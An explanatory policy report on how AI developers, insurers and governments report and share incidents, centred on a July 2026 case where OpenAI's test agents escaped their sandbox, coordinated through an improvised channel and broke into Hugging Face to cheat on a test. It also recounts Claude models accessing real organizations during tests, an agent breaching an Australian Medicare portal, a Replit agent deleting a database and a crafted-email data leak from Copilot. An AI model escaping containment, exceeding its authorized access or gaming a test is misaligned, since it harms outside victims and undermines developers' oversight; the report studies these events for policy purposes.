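# Incident reporting and information sharing among AI developers and insurers, and the government's part in it

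## Who learns what when an AI system fails

When an AI system fails, the firm that built it usually holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the test set-up and the model itself. Other firms run similar systems and could prevent the same failure if they knew how it happened. The firm that built the system can pass on what it knows in two ways. In incident reporting, it tells a government body or another central recipient about a failure or near miss. In information sharing, firms tell one another what they know about incidents, threats and software flaws, directly or through an intermediary. Airlines and banks have done both for decades, but AI developers have barely begun. Governments are still deciding what to require of them and what to leave voluntary.

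In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the public record of the incident is unusually full.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs an online repository where people publish AI models and datasets. That summer OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems when working as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers try to run such tests in an environment cut off from the internet. They also switch off some of the public product's safeguards to find out the most a model can do.

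OpenAI described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) how agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and, over several days around July 11, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They did this to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

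Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its engineers had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model was behind them. OpenAI had records that would have identified the model, but did not know they were relevant. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. The company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this publicly on July 21.

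So a developer can hold evidence of a failure without knowing what it shows. Information was scattered even within OpenAI. In late May, one team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know this. The first public statement, from OpenAI (2026), credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally but gave no date for the discovery, which came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

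### What the others wanted to know

OpenAI was the *developer* here, the firm that builds and trains the model, and it was also running the agents itself. More often a second firm will be involved, the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own business. In an example from Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a company lets an agent into its network to fix security holes, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. The deployer sees the loss, but only the developer is well placed to find out whether the same model has done the same thing to anyone else.

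Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, wanted a full account, and its chief executive called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). Other AI companies wanted the same, for their own protection. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Penligent had listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had yet to explain, including how the model got out and what it accessed. Michele Catasta, president of the AI company Replit, told the magazine that the whole industry should expect more such events.

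On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic halted all its own security tests and began searching their records, without waiting for the details of OpenAI's case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Claude had used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing contractor had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

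This is good evidence that incident information is valuable to a rival. Anthropic learned where to look from little more than the fact that such an incident had happened. Repairing a weakness, or judging how likely a failure is to recur, takes much more detail.

Governments mostly learned of the attack after the press did. The FBI had heard from the victim, and OpenAI noticed only after that, according to people who spoke to Reuters and were cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official of that office told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had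 come close to the same conclusion in July. Most of the law's categories require physical injury or worse, and the remaining one depends on contested questions such as whether a model deceived its developer. They object that this is backwards, because a firm often needs an investigation to answer those questions, and the report is meant to start one.

In a letter to OpenAI dated September 2, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, asked questions that an earlier exchange of letters and two published investigations had left unanswered (Casar, 2026). He asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized bounds, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. He also asked whether the company had told any government agency about the July attack, as its earlier reply had not named any.

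An insurer would ask Casar's first question too. An *insurer* takes on a firm's possible losses for a premium, which it sets by estimating how often those losses occur and how much they cost. A *reinsurer* insures insurers, so it worries most about one event that hits many policyholders together, such as a fault in a model that thousands of firms use. Insurers normally learn about such events from claims. Claims Journal says the July incidents produced no reported damage, and Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, found no public sign of a claim by Hugging Face or under any policy OpenAI holds. From what outsiders can tell, the most serious agent failure of the summer therefore added nothing to insurers' usual records. Rosanes writes that the wording of many policies assumes a human attacker, and it is unclear whether they would pay a victim when there was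 none. Some insurers are discussing AI exclusions for such risks.

### Reporting, sharing and disclosure

The companies sent several kinds of message in those weeks. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was incident reporting. OpenAI shared information when it told JFrog, the maker of a software tool its agents had exploited, about the flaws the agents had found, so that JFrog could fix them. Anthropic's notices to its three victims were also information sharing, although a law may treat warning victims as a separate duty. The blog posts were public disclosure.

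The audience affects what a sender is willing to write. A public post reaches attackers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers as well as the engineers who could learn from it, and the sender cannot take it back. The sender also decides what it contains. The 37 pages OpenAI published on August 26 left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR and Redwood saw about 1,300 agent transcripts, a lot by industry standards, but Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for these limits, such as time or security, but the resulting account contained little about the company's own decisions.

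A firm can disclose more in a confidential report to an agency, provided the agency keeps it confidential. Sharing between firms can give technical details to people who can use them the same day. However, those people often work for competitors, and firms that coordinate with competitors must consider antitrust law.

Even a private exchange between two firms can reach the government through a subpoena or the press through a lawsuit.

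### What a government can do

Governments have four ways to take part: they can compel reports, receive them, protect those who share, and convene the firms.

A government can compel disclosure in advance, through a statute like SB 53, or afterwards, through an investigation. California used an investigation after SB 53 had failed to apply. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, was also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. An investigator can ask for details that legislators didn't think to list. But Bonta's subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, and firms answer subpoenas through their lawyers.

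Receiving reports takes staff, expertise and secure storage. In California, the state's cybersecurity center receives them, and developers can file confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers must send the center both incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a state agency is the best final recipient. They argue that society gets little benefit for the burden of reporting if a report stays in an office with little authority, and that some state laws restrict sharing developers' internal risk assessments with officials elsewhere who could act on them.

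Protection means reducing the legal risk of sharing information. One form is a *use limit*, which restricts what the recipient may do with a report, for instance by barring its use to punish the sender. Another form protects exchanges between firms. A bill of July 2026 would give AI developers an affirmative defense against claims over their cooperation with rivals. A developer could defeat such a claim by showing that it acted in good faith and only to counter a listed AI security risk. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, existing law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats.

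Anthropic ended its account of July 30 by encouraging other laboratories to search their own test records, but it could not require them to. A government could have called the developers together that week, asked each to run the same search, and pooled the answers. The industry has its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, but no private body can require a firm to attend.

One office will struggle to do all four jobs. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta promised to hold developers accountable if they let their models carry out cyberattacks, and his department invited anyone with information about such incidents to get in touch. A developer's lawyer would see that the department could use what the developer reports against it.

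### Why a useful report is dangerous to send

A useful report covers what broke, who noticed, when they noticed and what they did about it. OpenAI, for example, admitted that a team had seen warning signs in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. This admission is probably the most valuable part of the account for another developer, because it concerns how warnings get lost inside a company, which can happen anywhere. It also gives a plaintiff evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger.

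Legal use of OpenAI's disclosures began before that admission. On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, warned of court sanctions if it did not, and asked it to stop tests of this type. Three of the categories reuse phrases from OpenAI's post and its updates. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an inquiry in response to the findings in the fuller account of August 26, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details.

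Besides facing lawsuits and penalties, a company that discloses a failure may lose customers, and its insurer may raise the premium. The events of 2026 offer less evidence about these commercial risks than about the legal ones. Hugging Face agreed in September to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion, so publishing its breach did not ruin it, but buyers are more forgiving of a company that was attacked than of one that caused the harm.

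Arnold and Llerena conclude that, while reporting stays voluntary, firms that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than firms that withhold it. The incentive they describe is real, but the summer's record only partly supports it. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and the public before OpenAI understood its own role, so OpenAI could not have expected the incident to stay quiet for long. Anthropic could have kept quiet, because two of its victims had noticed nothing. It still came forward, nine days after OpenAI, a larger rival, had taken the worst of the attention. The 15 attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI. The federal inquiry covers both companies and others, so it does not single out firms that volunteered information.

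After a hacker stole internal information from OpenAI in 2023, executives decided not to tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data was involved, and the company did not inform the FBI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The public learned of the theft from the press the following year. Since the July attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have other motives, but a company that has already borne the consequences of disclosing an incident has an interest in a rule that makes its competitors disclose too.

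## What counts as an incident, a near miss and a loss

In August a California official told legislators that the July attack fell below the state's threshold for a report. It could have qualified under one of the many other definitions in use. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. One definition they found even included events in which AI was beneficial. People record the events their definition covers, so every later count depends on that definition.

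### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim classify events by how close they come to causing harm. A *hazard* is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. The hazard becomes a *situation* when the system is in an environment where that harm could happen. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of something outside the system's control. A *harm event* is an event that caused harm. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations *issues*, and near misses and harm events *incidents*. An issue can last for months, while an incident happens at a particular time.

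The July attack went through all four stages. The hazard was that OpenAI's models could break into computers. The situation arose when they were run in a test environment they could escape. The near miss came in late May, when an agent reached the internet, apparently without harming anyone. The harm event was the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Near misses are worth collecting mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Older industries already use such data. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules that require no-blame investigations of near misses, and banking rules that treat them as an input to risk management.

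The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses some of the same words differently. It counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has actually led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident is a hazard. The escape in May was therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. Anyone who merges data from the two schemes has to check which meaning applies.

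The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers contribute, by contrast accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that recent laws tend to cover narrower categories of serious harm.

In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that an outsider can exploit. Wei and Heim avoid the term for AI hazards because a model can do harm with no attacker involved. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the system, so it needs details about the attacker, whereas safety reporting is about protecting outsiders from the system itself. The July attack needed both kinds of report because Hugging Face had suffered an ordinary break-in, but the intruder was a product that another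 company was testing.

An *insured loss* is a cost that an insurance policy covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides the losses from AI agents into damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation, and liability to other people who sue. Many harm events never become insured losses, because the victim has no cover or makes no claim. Sometimes nobody knows in advance whether a policy will cover a loss. Trout and colleagues say that most agent risk now sits in older policies as silent coverage, meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI.

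### Hard cases

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a retailer. It runs on time and raises no errors, but gets one refund in twenty wrong. The customers who receive too little have suffered a harm event, but the retailer's monitoring shows no problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, not just silent errors, but it suggests that automated monitoring misses many of them.

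The refund agent also makes incidents hard to count. Each wrong refund could be an incident, or the underlying fault could be one incident with many victims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and includes later lawsuits and fines in it. That rule is sensible for research, but an insurer might still receive a hundred separate claims for one incident.

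A near miss has to be an event that could have caused harm, and the developer usually judges whether an event qualifies. If a model escapes a test and harms nobody, a developer that would rather not report it can deny that it was a near miss by saying that the next layer of security would have held. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between near misses and realized incidents as an open problem. Representative Casar asked OpenAI how often a model had acted outside its authorized bounds, and a reporting scheme could use the same test, which doesn't require guessing what might have happened. The test would also cover trivial events, such as an agent opening a file in the wrong folder, so the scheme would need a minimum level of seriousness.

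The OECD's definition includes a "circumstance or series of events", so it could cover a model update that makes millions of conversations slightly worse, if the harm is of a listed kind. In practice, such an update might go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produce a distinct event to report.

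*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate of harm can depend on the counting method. The paper estimates how many US conversations involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025, the researchers found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. Six were individual cases. Two others described whole populations of users or chatbots, which raised the estimated number of harms to between 10,014 and 110,025. An estimate from usage figures, mostly OpenAI's, came to about 4 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and company data suit such private, diffuse harms better than incident reports do. A reporting scheme could still treat a model update as the reportable event, since the developer knows its date and can compare conversations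 before and after.

The fourth case is a weakness that a researcher finds and nobody exploits. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) recorded this as a demonstrated capability because they found no documented harm to a customer. They contrasted it with a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. In Wei and Heim's terms, the Copilot flaw was a "situation" because the product was already in use.

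Totals that combine the two can mislead. Of the registry's 487 records, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures of flaws, and only 5 of those involved realized harm. The other 202 came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved realized harm. The overall share of records with realized harm, 38%, mostly reflects how many records of each type the registry happens to hold. "Never exploited" can only mean "not known to have been exploited", because a successful data thief has no reason to announce the theft.

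A copyright claim over training data can cost an insurer a lot of money even if the model worked as its developer intended. The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of intellectual property law and covers a system's development as well as its malfunction, so a proven breach can be an incident. Kumar and colleagues exclude training-data disputes from their registry, which is reasonable because they want to know how agents fail. Whether the insurer has a loss depends on the policy. If the policy covers defense costs, the insurer has a loss even when the developer wins.

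A report is more useful if it records separately whether harm occurred, whether the system malfunctioned, whether anyone attacked it and whether anyone paid, because a single label cannot cover all four.

### What goes into a report

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, treat which events a scheme covers and what information it collects about them as separate design choices. Existing report forms differ widely in the information they collect. Sidhu and colleagues compared three. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, including its software version, and initially asks for little about causes. The OECD's 2025 framework collects more about how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and what kind of error contributed. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology adds technical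 documentation and more detailed measures of harm, such as whether the harm can be remedied. Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to a disagreement about whether a report should support a full causal analysis or just flag an event that deserves investigation.

Readers of incident reports also need different information. An engineer wants to reproduce the failure and needs the model version, the permissions, the safeguards and the sequence of actions. A regulator wants to know who was hurt, how badly, whether the incident is over and when the company found out. An underwriter, who decides for an insurer whether to cover a risk and at what price, wants to know the cost, the amount of activity that produced it and which other policyholders depend on the same component. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments.

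Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the sender marks dates and amounts as known, estimated or unknown, and can add detail in later reports. The example below adapts it to the July attack, using the public record, and adds a row on exposure for the underwriter.

| Field | Entry | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | About July 11, 2026 (estimated); first warning signs in late May | All three |
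| Detection date | Hugging Face: by July 16. OpenAI: July 20 (known) | Regulator, engineer |
| System | Several OpenAI models running as agents in a security test, with some safeguards off | Engineer, underwriter |
| What the system did | Left the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems in order to cheat on the test | Engineer, regulator |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another; about 700 in the attack | Engineer |
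| Harm | Access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials; no sign of tampering with public models | Regulator, underwriter |
| Suspected factors | Software flaws that the agents found; a May warning that did not reach the leaders handling a related incident | Engineer, regulator |
| Human attacker | None | Underwriter, regulator |
| Shared components | A JFrog software tool that other firms may also use | Underwriter, engineer |
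| Cost | Unknown; no public sign of an insurance claim | Underwriter |
| Exposure | Number of comparable test runs: unknown | Underwriter |

The public record covers, at least in outline, most of what the engineer and regulator would ask, but it has nothing on cost or exposure. Few disclosures include either number, possibly because an engineer can fix the flaw without them. Anthropic's was an exception, and its figures work out to about one incident in 47,000 test runs.

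### Why database counts are not rates

A rate needs a denominator, and public databases do not have one. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that a raw count mixes together. As a simple product, they are:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone records*

A count of incidents can double because people use AI twice as much, because each use has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists have started to pay attention. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for self-harm, the number of bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million between 2024 and 2025. The number of conversations in which people sought help rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. These rough figures extend ChatGPT data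 to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in them. If they are about right, total harm grew because people sought help more often, even though the average conversation became safer.

The third factor, the recorded share, depends on how a database finds its material. In the first half of 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Its contributors mostly submit news articles they happen to read, and human editors sort them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to classify them. It can count one event as several if articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it also picks up trend stories. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for self-harm cases in 2025, they got 77 matches, of which three remained after they removed duplicates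 and trend stories.

Before a harm reaches either database, someone has to notice it, recognize that AI was involved, write it down and tell a reporter or contributor. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic, English-language cases with a vocal victim to be recorded. As an example of a harm that would be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalizes residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it.

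Abraham and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, tested the database's counts against better data from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. When the researchers used each series to sort the months into phases of rising, stable or falling risk, the results matched 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from scope, as the database also covers Teslas with a human supervising. Even so, the match is poor for a field that the press follows closely.

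In the same study, the raw count of incidents was essentially flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles drifted downward. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it does not establish that the cars became safer, but testing for a change in the rate required mileage data as well as the count.

The databases remain useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur. Mengesha and colleagues also treat their counts as a reasonable lower bound for most harms, and argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as the biases stay the same from year to year. The biases probably changed for agent incidents in 2026, because OpenAI's announcement in July prompted the search that brought Anthropic's older incidents into the public record.

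## Reports that developers must make to governments

The public databases can record a failure only after somebody outside the company has noticed it, but a government can require the developer to report what happened. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring such reports about AI. Legislators wrote those laws mainly to inform officials, and very little of what the officials receive will reach rival developers or insurers.

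### Who must report

The state laws follow California's template. A *frontier developer* is a firm that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

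New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights its 72-hour reporting deadline as markedly different from California's. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Its definitions and thresholds are very similar to those in the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

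The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. It requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines are set out in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring and AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

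| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general | January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
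| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authorities | December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |

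The Illinois entries draw on Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A California report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to. New York copied these four items. The European Code requires much more. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents: a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective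 actions and an analysis of root causes. Signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They must also look for incidents in the press and in research, and give users and other firms a clear way to report them. None of these lists includes the exposure figure that an underwriter would need.

The penalties differ even more. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. Both states fine only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its legal duty to report faces no fine under these laws. Under Article 55 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue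 of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Member states set the penalties for breaches of Article 73.

### What counts as reportable

California's law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
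3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

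Only the fourth category can cover an event that has hurt nobody. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to tell the state only if someone is injured as a result. Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to events that result in harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to loss of property.

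The EU uses the term "serious incident", which, according to Sidhu and colleagues, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list and has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but it too requires that harm has occurred, so it excludes near misses.

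### Who can read the reports

None of these laws gives rival developers or insurers access to the individual reports. California exempts them from its public records act. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

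That annual report is the only document from which a rival or an insurer might learn something, and California has not yet produced one. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. The report may contain little detail, because so few firms train frontier models that a description detailed enough for an engineer would often identify the firm that reported the incident. The law also requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

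New York's rules are similar, with the first annual report due in 2028. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also keeps a report exempt from disclosure after the office that receives it has passed it to another government body. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurance companies, so officials who read AI incident reports will work in the same department as officials who regulate AI insurance. The law gives insurers themselves no access to the reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident.

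Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor and, within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a redacted copy with a summary. Skadden notes that the auditor must explain each way the developer failed to comply with the law. Not reporting an incident would presumably count, so a rival or insurer could learn from the audit that a developer had mishandled an incident, though perhaps not what the incident was.

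The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and does not require them to publish incident reports.

These secrecy rules bind the agencies, so a developer can still show its own report to anyone. An insurer could ask to see it before agreeing to cover the firm. The rules also do little to protect the developer from the state. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, who sues for penalties.

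### The July attack and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, which rules out the categories that require injury. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but the damage was far below the scale in the definition. The remaining category is deception. The exclusion for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because the company was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. According to KQED, the models were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers. But the state would still have had to find both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that they demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web reported that the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either.

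New York's law would have given the same result if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition as California's. Illinois's law probably would have too, because its definition is closely related. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and will have the same gap that the July attack exposed.

The EU's Article 55 is the existing duty most likely to have applied. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a statement in which OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. That model was already on the market. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which allows five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If this breach was serious enough, the report was due around July 25. Such reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

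OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced it the next day, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have revealed it sooner. A duty to report could have made more difference in May, when one OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet. A regulator could have received a report about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face if the law had required companies to report loss of control even without an injury, and had treated that team's knowledge as the company's.

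OpenAI has since proposed an amendment to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording would cover some near misses, but the passage calls only for monitoring, which would give the state no information unless developers also had to report what they found.

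California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November without waiting for an amendment, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

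The breach in Australia shows a different weakness, which is that reporting rules may not require a developer to tell the government whose system was breached. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither California's definition nor New York's would have covered the incident unless it met the test for deception. An EU reporting duty might have applied if the agent ran on a model sold in Europe, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

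Australia would still have depended on someone to pass the information on. California's law does not list foreign governments among the bodies the state may send reports to. New York's office could perhaps send one to Australia, since it may share reports with "other governmental entities". Neither state requires the developer to tell the victim. Australia's own privacy law puts the duty to notify on the organization that held the data, which is little help if that organization has not noticed the intrusion. For a breach like this one, requiring the developer to promptly warn the system's owner would have helped more than any of the reporting laws.

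### Crash reports from makers of automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required rival AI developers to report failures since June 2021, when it issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies that make or operate automated vehicles. It publishes most of what they send. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake under a human's supervision. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact. NHTSA issued the order under its existing power to investigate safety defects, so it did not need a new statute.

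The trigger for reporting a crash is much easier to apply than California's definition of a critical safety incident. For serious crashes, the company checks whether anyone died or went to a hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It does not have to decide whether its software was at fault. Companies must also report less serious crashes of driverless cars in monthly batches.

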